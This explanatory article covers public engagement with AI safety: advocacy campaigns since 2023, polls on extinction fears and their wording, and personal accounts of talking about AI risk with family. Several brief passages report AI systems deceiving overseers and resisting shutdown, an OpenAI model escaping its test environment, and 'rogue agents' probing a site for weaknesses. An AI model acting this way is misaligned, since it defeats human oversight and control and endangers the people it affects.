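# Public engagement in AI safety: how people talk about advanced AI and whether outreach changes opinion

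## What public engagement on AI safety is and how its effects are measured

Public engagement on AI safety is how people outside the field learn about, discuss and respond to the risks of advanced AI, meaning AI systems at least as capable as people across most tasks. Part of it is outreach, which is any deliberate attempt to inform or persuade the public, from a conversation with a relative to a national campaign. The rest is unplanned and happens at home, at work and in comment threads. Researchers study how people talk about advanced AI and whether outreach changes what they believe and which policies they support.

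### Why some advocates turned to the public

*How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarises the worry about advanced AI: many experts believe that we will soon create AIs far smarter and more powerful than humans, and there is a good chance that we will not be able to control what they do. AI far beyond human ability is usually called superintelligence. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes several routes to catastrophe, including people using AI to design biological weapons, systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, and AI that improves AI faster than anyone can follow. Researchers often estimate the probability of such a catastrophe, which they call p(doom). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and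 pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. These figures are personal judgements, as there is no agreed method for calculating them.

For years the people who held these views mostly kept them among researchers, executives and officials. They feared that publicity might set off the race they wanted to prevent, according to the April 2026 Transformer article *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The fear had some basis, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI. Some participants in a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, gave more ordinary reasons. One pointed out that the field was tiny and consisted largely of computer scientists with no particular talent for talking to people, and that the average person cared far more about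 the economy and health care. Another recalled that the field's thinkers had little faith in broad outreach and sometimes discouraged those who wanted to try it. A third disagreed that the community had been unprepared and credited twenty years of groundwork with making the concern respectable.

The clearest change of course came at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By about 2003 he had decided that greater intelligence does not bring greater morality, and the institute turned to alignment, which is roughly the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Its outreach was aimed at technical audiences until 2023. MIRI explained in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it changed its approach because OpenAI's new models were more impressive than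 some of its staff had expected, the public and policymakers were more receptive to arguments about extinction than expected, and prominent scientists had begun to voice the same fear. It had also lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, so it made an international agreement to halt AI progress its first objective and used communications to support it.

MIRI's case for seeking public support for such an agreement, set out in its May 2024 communications strategy, was that elected politicians want to please their constituents, so regulation becomes more likely as more of the public calls for it. Lisa Thiergart, also of MIRI, disagreed. She wanted technical arguments aimed at government advisers and decision makers in the laboratories, and expected these to achieve more over the next one to three years than a push for substantial regulation. The commentator Anton Leicht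 objected for a different reason in an interview with Transformer. He argued that a popular movement that takes up everybody's grievances may drop extinction from its demands and squander the field's expert credibility.

### Outreach from 2023 to 2026

The large efforts to engage the public on AI safety all followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, though a few people started earlier. Rob Miles started a YouTube channel in 2017, and Kelsey Piper began writing for the news site Vox in 2018. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It gathered 31,810 signatures. That same month Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article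 was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) dates the institute's "new wave of public outreach" from that article and the TED talk that followed. On 30 May 2023 scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also records that leaders from Meta had not signed.

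In 2025 advocates began to produce work for a mass audience. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, made a documentary-style film about "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI development runs out of control. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (ChanaMessinger, 2025) reports that the team had hoped for 15,000 to 50,000 views and got 8.9 million by December. *New Video* (ChanaMessinger and Floyd, 2026) puts the figure past 10 million by the following March. In September Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book for general readers. MIRI's newsletter promoting it, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called the book the institute's "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public". That autumn the Future of Life Institute launched a second statement, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists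 broadly agree that it is safe. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names signatories as politically far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute counts more than 134,000 signatories.

Public debate about AI safety widened in 2026. In February, the Future of Life Institute opened a multimillion-dollar American campaign for AI safety rules. In March, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). In September, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, drew more than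 100 million views and introduced the extinction debate to people who had never encountered it. In late November, Common Dreams quoted a congresswoman who demanded to know how many more engineers would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated the industry (*Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, 2026).

### From a message to a policy

Most of this activity is meant to influence policy through a series of steps. A person has to meet the message, understand it and believe it. They then have to change a policy attitude, meaning their support for or opposition to a measure such as safety standards or a pause in development. The issue has to become more salient, meaning more important to that person compared with other issues. The person has to talk about it or act on it. Finally, a politician has to respond. People can drop out at any step, so evidence that outreach achieves one step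 doesn't show that it achieves the next.

Reach is the easiest step to measure, and campaigners report it most often. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder, a mother who was scrolling through the warnings on her way home from her children's school and stopped in her tracks. A view count does not distinguish her from someone who clicked away after a minute. The 80,000 Hours team calculated that its first film cost $0.11 per hour of viewing. But ChanaMessinger concedes that the team has no good data on who watches or whether the film changes behaviour, and estimates that an hour of viewing is worth somewhere between one three-hundredth and a third as much as an hour of reading on the organisation's website.

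Wide reach also doesn't make a claim more credible. Lichtenberg notes that Jan Leike's 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI was nearly identical to Coxon's but drew 6.1 million views, a small fraction of Coxon's total. One explanation he considers is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. This process can spread true warnings as readily as false ones, because a claim seems more plausible when people keep hearing it, whatever the evidence.

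People may also hear a message clearly but take it to mean something the speaker didn't intend. Axios explains that inside an AI lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside the lab compare it with a one-in-ten chance that a plane will crash.

People's attitudes to AI policy also may not follow from their beliefs about extinction risk. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes an October picnic where people from AI companies and protest groups discussed a slowdown. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches AI agents at a software company, supported international cooperation to slow the race and said there were plenty of reasons "without even talking about the end of the world", such as hacking incidents and misuse. Someone else might think extinction quite possible and still oppose a pause because they expect a rival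 country to carry on. A pollster who asked only about a slowdown would learn little about what either of them believes about extinction.

Many people say they worry about AI, but the issue has had low salience, meaning that they consider other problems more important. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Yet in June 2025 surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. These figures predate the arguments of 2026. The paper also cites research finding that elites and institutions do more than popular demand to decide the outcome on issues of low salience.

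Alarming people about AI also doesn't show them how to respond. After Coxon's post, Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that such warnings leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next. The makers of the 80,000 Hours film want viewers to act on what they have learned, but admit they are not sure what viewers should do. The Center for AI Safety suggests writing to elected representatives. MIRI asks people who already know the subject to talk to friends and family, and to report what happened when people came across its material. Even if voters do make demands, politicians may do little in response, and MIRI itself expects most AI legislation to end in ineffective compromise.

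The order of the steps is not fixed. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains AI risk to non-specialists, told Transformer that advocates should go to people who worry about their children or about data centres and take "side roads" to the subject of extinction. This is a choice of framing, the aspect of an issue that a message stresses. Such a campaign could raise salience and win support for regulation without changing beliefs about extinction. Whether that counts as success depends on which laws the supporters ask for, which is another form of Leicht's worry.

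### Polls, experiments and before-and-after surveys

Researchers can describe how people talk about advanced AI by asking them or by observing what they say. Whether outreach changes opinion is a causal question, so answering it requires an estimate of what the same people would have thought without the outreach.

In a poll, researchers ask a sample of people the same questions at one time. If they draw the sample at random from the population, they can estimate how far off the result is likely to be by chance, which is about three percentage points either way for 1,000 respondents. Many online polls instead use opt-in samples of people who signed up for a panel. Pollsters weight the answers so that the sample matches the census on age, sex and education, but weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured. For example, panel members may spend more time online than other people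 and have encountered more AI there.

A poll's wording and the way campaigners report its results matter as much as its sampling. Only 5% of Americans supported unregulated development in a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its superintelligence statement. In the same press release, Hardin quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll result doesn't establish this, because some of the 95% may have had no opinion and others may want the race regulated rather than ended. Repeated polls with identical wording can show that opinion has changed, but not why.

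A survey experiment can test, within limits, whether a message changes opinion. Researchers randomly assign respondents to see different messages and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every other respect, including ones nobody thought of. The treatment effect is the average difference in an outcome between people who received a message and people who did not.

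In a hypothetical experiment, researchers recruit 4,000 people and randomly assign half to watch a short film about AI risk and half to watch one about gardening. Afterwards, 45% of the AI-film group support a pause in AI development, compared with 40% of the gardening-film group, so the estimated treatment effect is five percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference would vary by chance, is √(0.45 × 0.55/2,000 + 0.40 × 0.60/2,000), or about 1.6 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly two points to eight. News from that week, such as a resignation at an AI company, could not explain the difference, because both groups lived through the same week.

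Now suppose that a campaign group shows the same film to 2,000 people at public screenings, and asks them about a pause beforehand and again a week later. Support rises from 40% to 45%. This is a before-and-after survey without a control group, so the film may not have caused the five-point rise. The resignation might account for all of it, and so might people failing to return the second form. If 222 of the 1,200 people who were not in favour at the start never reply, the 800 who were in favour make up 45% of the remaining 1,778, even if nobody has changed their mind.

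Those who do reply know what the organisers hope to hear, which can produce a demand effect, a change in answers that comes from guessing what the researcher or speaker wants. The effect is likely to be strong at a screening or talk, where the speaker may be in the room. Random assignment does not remove it, because people who have just watched a film about AI risk can guess the purpose of the next question more easily than a control group that has watched one about gardening. Researchers can reduce the problem by hiding the link between the film and the questions, or by asking for something that takes effort, such as a letter to a representative. Asking the questions again some weeks later also helps, and shows whether any change in opinion has lasted.

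An opt-in sample is less of a problem in an experiment than in a poll because both groups come from the same panel, though the film might affect people who never join panels differently. A harder problem is that participants in an experiment usually watch everything the researchers show them. On YouTube, where viewers could leave at any time, they watched an average of 29% of the 80,000 Hours film.

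## Opinion polls: what the public believes about advanced AI and what has changed

National polls agree that by the autumn of 2026 most Americans were worried about AI and large majorities wanted its developers to meet safety standards. Their figures for fear of extinction range from 16% to 73%, largely because pollsters ask about it in such different ways. Polls that repeated the same questions show that Americans have become more negative about AI since 2021, but it is harder to tell whether the alarming events of 2026 contributed much to the change.

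### Opinion in September and October 2026

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked American adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which add up to the 73% in the release's headline. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

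Support for safety rules was even higher. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, and 9% opposed it. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that 81% thought safety more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% put innovation first.

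Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Campaigners who talk mainly about losing control of superintelligence are therefore describing the greater worry of only a third of the public. But people could choose only one danger, so the poll doesn't show how many of the 52% also fear autonomous AI.

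That same month, on 13–15 September, the London firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called the risk almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. About half thought that AI leaders who issue such warnings believe them, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If both samples represent the same public, at least about a quarter of adults distrust these leaders but think their warnings about extinction are sincere.

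On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Overall, Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. For a fourth September poll, the research centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago questioned 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel on 24–28 September (margin of error 2.9 points). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly.

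The same respondents rated aims for the government's approach to AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. About half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage, so his main argument appeals to an aim that fewer respondents rated highly.

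Supporters of both parties are worried about AI, Democrats more than Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI development was too fast. In Politico's, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) polled 2,545 adults from another randomly recruited panel on 9–13 October, with a margin of error of two points. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans in that poll saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI.

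It is less clear whether people who know more about AI worry more. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March release with the same title as September's, groups the answers of 1,397 adults by how much they thought they knew about AI. Half of those who said they knew a great deal were very concerned about AI, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But the first group was also far more excited about AI, and slightly less likely to expect it to do more harm than good in their daily lives (54% against 61%).

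The link between familiarity with AI and opinion of it is similarly mixed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Among heavy users of AI, 29% expected it to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. But in *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that adults under 30 used AI more than older people did and were also more likely to expect it to harm society. These correlations don't show that learning about AI alarms or reassures anyone, because people who like AI will use it more and people who are frightened of it may read more about it.

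### How the wording changes the answer

Even when a survey asks generally whether AI is good or bad, the results depend heavily on the answers offered. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys from 2026, all with random samples. In October, Ipsos offered no middle answer and found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. In June, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 people whether they were more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It found that 52% were more concerned and only 9% more excited, because 37% chose the middle answer. When Annenberg let respondents say that the good and bad effects would be equal, 35% did, while 18% expected a positive effect and 39% a negative one.

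Estimates of American enthusiasm for AI range from 9% to 42%, depending on how the question is worded. Roser points out that more people were negative than positive in all five surveys, despite the differences in wording.

These general questions are also weak evidence of what people think about advanced AI, because respondents may have something else in mind. A parent who says AI is bad for society, for example, may be thinking of students using chatbots for homework. In February, Pew asked 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Gottfried and colleagues report that about three in ten mentioned chatbots and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction.

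Besides the three polls above that asked directly about extinction, two others asked people what might cause it. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) gave 1,128 members of its opt-in panel a list of possible causes and asked them to select up to three that were most likely. The Existential Risk Observatory, which sees public awareness as a route to regulation, surveyed 300 Americans on Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. Without giving them a list, it asked them to name three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years", starting with the most probable. It counted anyone who mentioned AI as aware of the risk, and accepted "robots" and "computers" but not "technology".

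| Poll | Date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Say how concerned you are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned; 38% very concerned |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | September 2026 | Rate the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher; 37% significant or almost certain |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | October 2026 | Rate human extinction as a risk of the growth of AI | 33% high risk |
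| Existential Risk Observatory | August 2026 | Name three possible causes of extinction, with no list | 34% mention AI |
| YouGov | August 2025 | Choose up to three causes from a list | 16% choose robots or AI |

The three polls that mentioned the risk in the question had more similar results than their headlines suggest. In each, between 33% and 38% of respondents gave one of the strongest answers. The headlines differ mostly in whether they also count people in the middle, who are somewhat concerned or see a moderate risk. A news story that counts them can report that a large majority fears extinction, rather than a third.

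None of these answers is an estimate of probability. Roser describes the 73% as people who believe there is a risk that AI could threaten human survival, which is true of anyone who thinks the chance is above zero. A person who is somewhat concerned might think the chance is one in three, or might think it is one in a thousand but worry because the loss would be so great. If the 17% in Politico's poll who called the destruction of humanity almost certain meant it literally, they are more pessimistic than Hinton, who puts the chance at 10% to 20%. Some of them may mean that humanity will end one day and that AI is a plausible cause. Others may have chosen the strongest answer to show that they dislike AI.

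Quinnipiac's two polls also suggest that part of the concern about survival may be general unease that people attach to whatever danger the interviewer mentions. In March, before Quinnipiac asked about survival, 38% of Americans said they were very concerned about AI in general. In September, the same share said they were very concerned about AI threatening human survival. This could be a coincidence, but one would expect fewer people to be very concerned about a single extreme danger than about everything AI might do.

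YouGov's list has the opposite fault, because respondents could choose only up to three causes. Someone who thinks AI is quite likely to cause extinction would still leave it out if three other causes seemed more likely. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). The limit may explain why slightly more Republicans (18%) than Democrats (12%) chose AI, the reverse of the pattern in the 2026 polls. Among Democrats, 56% chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so Democrats had fewer choices left for other causes.

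The Observatory's open question, which measures what comes to mind without help, already had 24% of people naming AI in December 2025, four months after 16% picked it from YouGov's list. This is surprising because fewer people would normally think of AI unaided than pick it from a list. However, the samples differ, and YouGov's list included asteroids and volcanoes, which people might not have thought of themselves, so it isn't possible to say how much of the gap comes from the wording alone.

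Answers to policy questions are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. Politico's poll asked people to choose between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and carrying on for the sake of the benefits, and 48% chose the pause and 31% carrying on. Many people who back a pause over carrying on seem to prefer a milder option when one is offered. A campaigner could accurately quote 30%, 48% or, by combining Quinnipiac's first two groups, 77%, but each figure measures support for something different.

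The 86% support for safety standards needs similar caution. Some people tend to agree with any reasonable-sounding proposal an interviewer reads to them, and the question mentioned only one cost, slower development. The 81% who ranked safety above staying at the forefront of AI partly address this objection, since that question weighed safety against something else people might want. Neither figure shows how a year of advertisements about lost jobs or Chinese competition would affect support.

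### Concern and salience

The autumn 2026 figures do not update Trippenbach and colleagues' five-country ranking of June 2025, in which AI came below problems such as war and unemployment. AP-NORC's list of priorities, for example, compares only aims within AI policy, so a person could call human control extremely important but care far more about the price of food and vote on that instead. The autumn polls also surveyed only Americans, so they do not show whether people elsewhere now rank AI higher.

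Americans also tend to expect AI to harm other people more than themselves, which may help keep the issue's salience low. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed respondents were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete, and 48% were not concerned at all. Gottfried and colleagues found a smaller gap, with 40% expecting AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 31% expecting it to have one on them personally. In the October poll reported by ABC News, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 49% called it bad for them personally.

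People can see and object to a data centre in their area, but the risk of extinction has no such local form. Annenberg asked about data centres between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and again in June and July. Opposition to new ones in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. When Quinnipiac asked opponents for their reasons in March, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. Ortutay and Sanders note that data centres were prominent in major races as the November midterm elections approached.

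Polls that rank political issues usually list "AI" as a single item alongside inflation and crime, so they count a voter who wants a treaty on superintelligence the same as one who wants a lower electricity bill. Advocates of AI safety therefore can't assume that their own concern explains AI's rise on the political agenda.

### What has changed since 2021

Americans' general view of AI has become much more negative. When Pew first asked in 2021, people who were more concerned than excited outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one. In June 2026, the ratio was more than five to one. Roser points out that Pew's first version of the question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they were, but this difference in wording is unlikely to account for so large a change.

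Quinnipiac's repeated question gives a better idea of when opinion moved. In April 2025, 44% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. By March 2026, 55% did. Over the same period, the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. The shift thus owed more to a decline in the number of undecided people than to a loss of optimists. In September 2026, after a summer of bad news about AI, 53% expected more harm than good, and the share expecting more good was still 34%.

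A two-point fall could easily be due to chance. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, and if September's was similar, the margin for the difference between the two is about 4.7 points. Opinion on this question could have risen by two or three points without the polls showing it, though they would almost certainly have shown a rise as large as the previous year's.

Answers to the Existential Risk Observatory's open question have changed much more. The share of respondents mentioning AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026. Each of the last two surveys had 300 respondents, so the standard error of the difference between them is √(0.24 × 0.76/300 + 0.34 × 0.66/300), or about 3.7 points. The 95% confidence interval for that ten-point rise runs from roughly 3 to 17 points, which excludes no change but is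 consistent with either a slight or a dramatic rise. The 27-point rise since December 2022 is more clearly large, with an interval of roughly 21 to 33 points.

The Observatory suggests, more tentatively, that awareness has been growing faster in 2026 than in the previous two years. In the raw figures, awareness has risen by about 1.25 points a month since December 2025, compared with 0.45 points a month over the 20 months before. But each rate depends on two small surveys, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two rates runs from about –0.3 to 1.9 points a month, so there may have been no acceleration.

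These calculations account only for chance. The Observatory's samples are opt-in, and Roser left such polls out of his comparison because they can be badly wrong. He cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew asked a random sample the same question and got 3%. A trend can be more reliable than any single figure because a constant bias cancels out, but Prolific's membership may have changed over four years. The Observatory acknowledges in its post on the August survey that some participants did not take every question seriously and that the 34% is not very meaningful by itself.

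The Observatory describes its series as a measure of awareness, though the question most directly measures how readily AI comes to mind when people think about extinction. Someone who lists nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change may have heard all about the risk from AI and think it less likely, and someone who lists "robots" may be remembering a film. News coverage could bring AI to mind more readily without changing anyone's judgement of how likely extinction is or what the government should do. Otto, who wrote up the December 2025 survey for the Observatory, thought that a majority for regulation aimed specifically at extinction risk was still unlikely.

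Annenberg's study avoids some of these difficulties, because 1,241 people answered in both waves. The share of the full sample expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country was 42% in February and March and 39% in June and July. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about two, so there is no evidence of growing pessimism. The survey could detect a shift in opinion, as it did with data centres. Quite a few people changed their answers about AI's effect on the country within four months, but these changes largely cancelled out. The correlation between a person's two answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everybody kept the same position relative to everybody else.

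### Whether the events of 2026 moved opinion

The news about AI in the summer and early autumn of 2026 was unusually alarming. An OpenAI model left its test environment. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a July letter on pacing development. In mid-September, The Express Tribune ran a headline about "rogue agents" from OpenAI that had probed Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, for weaknesses two months before a major hack. Jacob Coxon published his resignation post the same month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk called for slower development of advanced AI. Trump called the warnings a "hoax", then met several technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

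The Observatory suggests that this "rogue AI summer", together with faster progress in AI, may have raised awareness. The timing only partly fits, because the rise came between December 2025 and August 2026 and the survey can't show whether it came before or after the incidents. Nor can the survey separate the effects of an escaped model from those of better chatbots, films about AI risk or arguments over data centres, because everybody lived through all of them. The last survey took place in August, so it can't have picked up any effect of Coxon's post or the other warnings of September.

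The polls taken after those warnings have a different weakness. Quinnipiac's release presents the 73% as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which suggests a connection between the two. But the poll Quinnipiac published in March had no survival question, so there is no earlier figure to show whether opinion changed.

Comparable questions asked before and after the summer show little change in opinion. These include Quinnipiac's question about harm and good, and questions about the pace of development. In February, about two thirds of Pew's respondents said AI was advancing too fast, and in late September 64% of AP-NORC's said much the same. Roughly a fifth of Pew's respondents chose the "not sure" option, so if anything AP-NORC's version should have produced the higher figure.

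The warnings may still have had an effect. Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives, and someone who has just read about an escaped model might become more afraid for humanity without expecting AI to cause more trouble in their own life. Many Americans also already thought that AI was moving too fast, and a poll with no stronger option can't show whether they now feel this more strongly. The events may have made extinction come to mind more easily while leaving people's overall opinion of AI about the same. This guess fits the data, but the polls haven't tested it, since the two sets of figures come from different samples and different questions.

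Party politics may also have hidden some changes. Gottfried and colleagues found that between 2024 and February 2026 the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose by 20 points, to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. The overall share rose only from 62% to 67%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that period, which is a more likely cause than anything either party's supporters learned about AI. If Trump's dismissal of the warnings reassured some Republicans while the warnings alarmed Democrats, a national average could similarly stay level.

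Pollsters could get closer to an answer by asking an identical question just before and just after a major event. In its summer wave, for example, the Annenberg centre questioned 652 people between 16 and 28 June and another 668 between 7 and 19 July, so it could in principle compare opinion before and after an event in the first days of July. With groups of that size, however, the event would have to shift opinion by about seven points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

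## First-hand accounts and surveys: talking about AI with friends and family

Pollsters have often asked Americans what they think of AI but have rarely asked whether they discuss it with friends and family. No national survey seems to have measured how often people talk privately about the risks of advanced AI. Most of the evidence on such conversations comes from people who have written about their own, and nearly all of them were already worried.

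### Survey questions about conversation

The closest survey question comes from the Pew Research Center (2026), which asked 1,458 American parents of 13- to 17-year-olds in autumn 2025 whether they had ever talked with their teenager about using chatbots. About four in ten said they had, according to *Survey shows parents underestimate their teenagers' use of AI chatbots*, a summary of an article in The Hill. The question covers only conversations between parents and teenagers about using present-day tools. It would count a mother telling her son not to copy his homework from a chatbot, but might miss a conversation about whether AI would leave any jobs for him.

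Other large surveys ask about contact with AI rather than conversations about it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 36% of American adults interact with AI at least several times a day, but someone can do that without mentioning it to a friend. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,519 adults' answers to dozens of questions about risks, benefits, morality and research funding, but none about how often people discuss AI. In the closest item, 46.6% agreed that they had heard people say AI can "hallucinate", or make things up, though those people may have been relatives or television presenters.

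Pollsters know how to ask about awkward family conversations because they have done it for politics. YouGov (2025) found that 31% of Americans thought it very or somewhat likely that they would discuss politics at Thanksgiving that year. AP-NORC's *Turkey with a Side of Politics* (2017) found that 41% of women and 31% of men dreaded the prospect. Among staunch partisans, 28% were eager to join in, compared with 16% of others. Politics is only an analogy for AI, but if the people with the strongest views on AI are also the keenest to talk about it, the views heard at the table will be more extreme than those of most of the family.

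### What a question about advanced AI would have to ask

A survey question that only asks whether people talk about AI would count recommending a recipe chatbot and warning about superintelligence as the same thing. The research firm Second Raven makes a similar complaint about existing polls in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*. A new question would therefore have to describe its subject in ordinary words. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours that she thinks of her retired aunt, who might be puzzled even by the statement that AI recognises patterns in data.

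A suitable question might be, "In the past month, have you talked with family or friends about the possibility that AI will become more capable than people and that we will lose control of it?" Asking about "ever" instead of the past month would include a joke about robots from years ago. Researchers could ask the same question about chatbots and about AI's effects on jobs and children, which would show whether people rarely discuss catastrophe in particular or rarely discuss AI at all.

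The survey would also need a question about who raised the subject. Suppose 2% of adults each bring it up with ten other adults in a month, and no two of them choose the same listener. Another 20% of adults will then have had such a conversation without starting one. A poll showing that 22% had talked about losing control of AI could reflect wide public interest or a few persistent talkers. The poll would also miss people who wanted to say something but kept quiet, unless it included a question about that.

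These follow-up questions need a large sample. If one person in ten had had such a conversation, a poll of 1,000 would reach about 100 of them, and the margin of error on their answers would be about ten percentage points. A survey about five times as large, like Pew's in February 2026, would reduce it to about four. Recruiting that many people cheaply from an online panel could distort the results. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared a Prolific sample with a nationally representative one and found substantial differences in attitudes to AI, though the Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex.

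Ideally, researchers would question both people in a conversation. Pew did something similar by surveying teenagers and their parents. CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* reports that 64% of the teenagers said they used chatbots, while 51% of parents said their teenager did. Relatives who disagree about chatbot use could easily disagree about whether they had a serious talk about AI. For example, a daughter may remember warning her father about extinction, while he remembers hearing about her job.

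### Who writes the first-hand accounts

Most personal accounts of these conversations appear on forums whose members already take existential risk from AI seriously. People tend to post there when a conversation has gone badly and they want advice. They have less reason to write about a talk that went well, or one that ended after a sentence because nobody was interested. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who speaks publicly about AI risk, asked for comments on his own account. He preferred to hear from readers who accept that the risk is real, partly because they were more likely to have had the same experience.

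Such accounts establish that certain difficulties occur, and they describe what people tried in more detail than a poll could. But they can't show how common a difficulty is, and they give only the speaker's memory of what the listener said and felt. A problem is less likely to be peculiar to the forums if somebody outside them also describes it, so the technology journalist Lance Ulanoff is a useful witness. He normally calms people down about technology, and in TechRadar's *I tried to reassure a friend about AI at a party* he describes a conversation with an old school friend.

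### Fear of seeming odd and fear of upsetting people

An undergraduate in computer science described a conversation with their mother, who had asked why they wanted a PhD. The student had recently joined the effective altruism community, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, and replied that they wanted to help others, perhaps by reducing existential risks. The phrase startled her, so the student played it down, saying that things might not be so bad and that AI with good goals could solve many of the world's problems. She asked what would happen if its goals were not good, and the student said that AIs could kill off humanity.

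The student was relieved when the conversation moved on, but worried about having made a poor first impression. They asked the forum for an article or video that would explain the problem to the mother without sensationalism, and for advice on discussing career plans without people thinking they had joined a doomsday cult. The mother had asked only sensible questions. Part of the difficulty was that the conversation had gone from a degree to human extinction in four or five sentences, with no explanation of how one led to the other.

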